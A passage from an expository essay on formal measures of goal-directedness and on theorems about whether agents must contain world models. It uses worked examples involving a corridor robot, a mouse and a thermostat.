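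The corridor robot also fails if we swap its motor wires so that "step right" moves it left. It then pushes against the wall at cell 0 forever. Shakey would also have failed at first with reversed motors. But once a person corrected its list of what each action does, its planner could have found a new plan for the same goal. The corridor robot has no such list, so someone would have to rewrite its rules.

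This makes the test more informative than watching but more demanding, because the observer must be able to change the environment and make sure the agent can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents and their goals correctly, but the proof assumes that each agent responds optimally to every such change.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

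The goal is a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes. To avoid assuming that the agent is perfect, they consider a whole range of imaginary agents, each of which pursues *U* with a certain competence and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(β *U*(*s*, *b*)),

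where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers all available actions *b*. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent chooses the best action more and more reliably. If the real agent chooses among *k* actions each time, its goal-directedness towards *U* is

MEG = max_β E[ Σ ( ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ].

The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real agent does.

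Take a mouse that moves towards some cheese 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which also gives 80%, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

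The corridor robot can score much higher because it makes more decisions. Suppose it has ten steps to deliver the sample and can choose any of four actions at each step. Only one sequence succeeds in time, and the robot follows it, so it scores 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9. With a later deadline, more sequences would succeed, so its success would be weaker evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated agent that walks near a cliff in gusty wind. As they enlarged the target from one square to four in each direction, the agent's score for the true goal fell. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal narrower than the designers' explained its behaviour better.

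The result depends on what the goal is allowed to refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic controller gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every controller is optimal for some reward. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about other things, such as the agent's position. A low score may just mean that the observer didn't think of the right thing to measure.

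The score also depends on the environment in which the agent is observed. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand wall" predict nearly the same moves, so they would score about equally. If the coin is moved, the two goals predict different moves and their scores can differ.

False beliefs also make it hard to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that an agent crossing a grid may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken idea of where things are. The researchers therefore decoded a language model's map of the grid from its activations and judged its moves against that map.

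### Whether the world can be its own model

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to know how the world works, or at least how the agent expects it to work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the goals are known and uses the behaviour to infer how the world works.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must learn a *world model*, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. This result bears on Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. A robot like Herbert seems to need no model because it looks for a can instead of predicting where one will be.

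The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal as input, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
- For every goal up to a certain *depth*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

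A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "be in this state next" or "reach this state eventually". Its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also contain alternatives joined by "or", and the proof relies on these.

Suppose the wheels of a corridor robot sometimes slip, and we want to know the probability *p* that stepping right from cell 1 takes it to cell 2. We need a more capable robot than the one with four rules, since this one has to accept goals. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

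- close the gripper, then try the step ten times, returning to cell 1 each time, and reach cell 2 *at most* *k* times;
- open the gripper, then do the same and reach cell 2 *more than* *k* times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of these bets. If *p* is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | open |
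| 6 | 35% | 65% | open |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | close |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | close |

An optimal robot switches from opening to closing at *k* = 7, which indicates that *p* is about 7/10. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each *k*. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

A robot that isn't optimal may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With *N* attempts, which require a goal of depth 2*N* + 1, the estimate is wrong by at most

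√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.014 with a thousand. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.046 with a thousand attempts. An agent that handles very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If a step succeeds once in a thousand tries, the bound for ten attempts is 0.01, ten times the step's probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that probability.

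Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with little training and short goals to 0.031 for the best-trained agents with long goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the method still worked. However, these agents were built with a model that they used for planning, so the test shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without one acquire it.

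The theorem also doesn't show that an agent *uses* its model. The model's information is in how the agent responds to goals, much as Rosenschein's circuits could carry information that no part of them used.

### Agents that escape the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern only the next state. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. Suppose every action in cell 1 has the same chance of taking the robot to cell 2. Every action is then optimal for reaching cell 2, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the chance can't be inferred from the robot's choices.

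An agent with one fixed task can also fall outside these results, because it doesn't take goals as input and an observer can't offer it bets. The four-rule robot keeps stepping right until it senses the sample. If its wheels sometimes grip, it will eventually deliver the sample with probability one. The same four rules work whether the wheels grip 10% or 90% of the time, so the robot doesn't need to know how often they grip. Brooks's claim therefore still stands for robots like Herbert, which have one built-in task, but not for a robot that must carry out any long instruction a person might give it.

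*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler bets are enough to estimate *p*, the robot's chance of success on each attempt. We can ask the robot to choose between succeeding *r* times in a row, which has probability *p*ʳ, and failing *s* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*)ˢ. If a perfect robot prefers three successes to one failure, then *p*³ is at least 1 − *p*, so *p* is at least 0.68. If it also prefers one failure to four successes, these two choices place *p* between 0.68 and 0.72.

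Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is less than ½. An agent that chooses between the two original bets by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing.

The theorem holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in, but these agents need to know very little to satisfy its goals. With no deadline, an agent can choose its first action well and then wander at random, so it only has to know which first action is the better bet. If the goals concern what the agent senses instead of the true state, it may not need a model at all. Brooks suggested specifying wall-following by allowed sonar readings, which requires the robot to know less than a specification about the true state would.

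Other work looks at agents closer to those that researchers train in practice. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) supplies some of the evidence missing from Richens and colleagues' experiment, because its agents learned without a model. It reports on a simulated robot arm trained to reach just four goals. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate models, and controllers trained on those models did better at new goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives similar requirements for agents that do well only on average.

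*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the task description from the agent's input. The agent sees only what has happened to it so far, so if it succeeds across a family of tasks, its memory must contain whatever it needs to know about the current one.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, which seems to apply even to agents with one task. Richens and colleagues object that their theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator acts deterministically. Under the theorem, a controller that always does the same thing would count as a model.

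Control theory has a related but more rigorous claim, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, but it changes what "model" means. The model consists of beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent's internal states, and these beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would, given what the agent does and senses.

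Suppose a thermostat has one bit of memory, which is either "on" or "off". At each step, the room warms by one degree if the bit is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then senses the temperature. It sets the bit to "on" at 20 degrees or below, sets it to "off" at 24 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees.

Consider the set *R* that contains

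- "on" with any temperature from 20 to 23;
- "off" with any temperature from 21 to 24.

If the thermostat and the room start in *R*, they stay there. For example, if the bit is "on" at 23 degrees, the room reaches 24 degrees and the bit switches to "off". *R* is therefore an invariant, like those used in proofs for maintenance tasks. Every state in *R* meets the goal.

The observer can now read *R* as a set of beliefs. When the bit is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. If the room then warms by a degree and the sensor reads less than 24, a person with the same belief would conclude that the room is now between 21 and 23. This is consistent with the belief the observer attributes to "on". The person may forget details but may not add any without evidence.

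Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within the good states, from some starting point, exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof mostly translates the conditions on *R* into conditions on beliefs.

The beliefs attributed to a regulator may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should always begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject this because a regulator's model can be as trivial as the doorstop's.

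The thermostat has a model in their sense but not in Richens and colleagues'. An observer must already know how fast the room warms and cools to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. Nobody could work out these rates from the thermostat's rules, because the same rules would keep the room within range even if it warmed half as fast. Brooks could accept such beliefs without giving up his claim, since the thermostat measures the room's temperature at every step and never predicts it.

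The observer supplies the goal as well. A thermostat that keeps a room between 20 and 24 degrees also keeps it between 0 and 40, and the theorem applies to either range. We would have to ask the thermostat's designer which range it was meant to keep.
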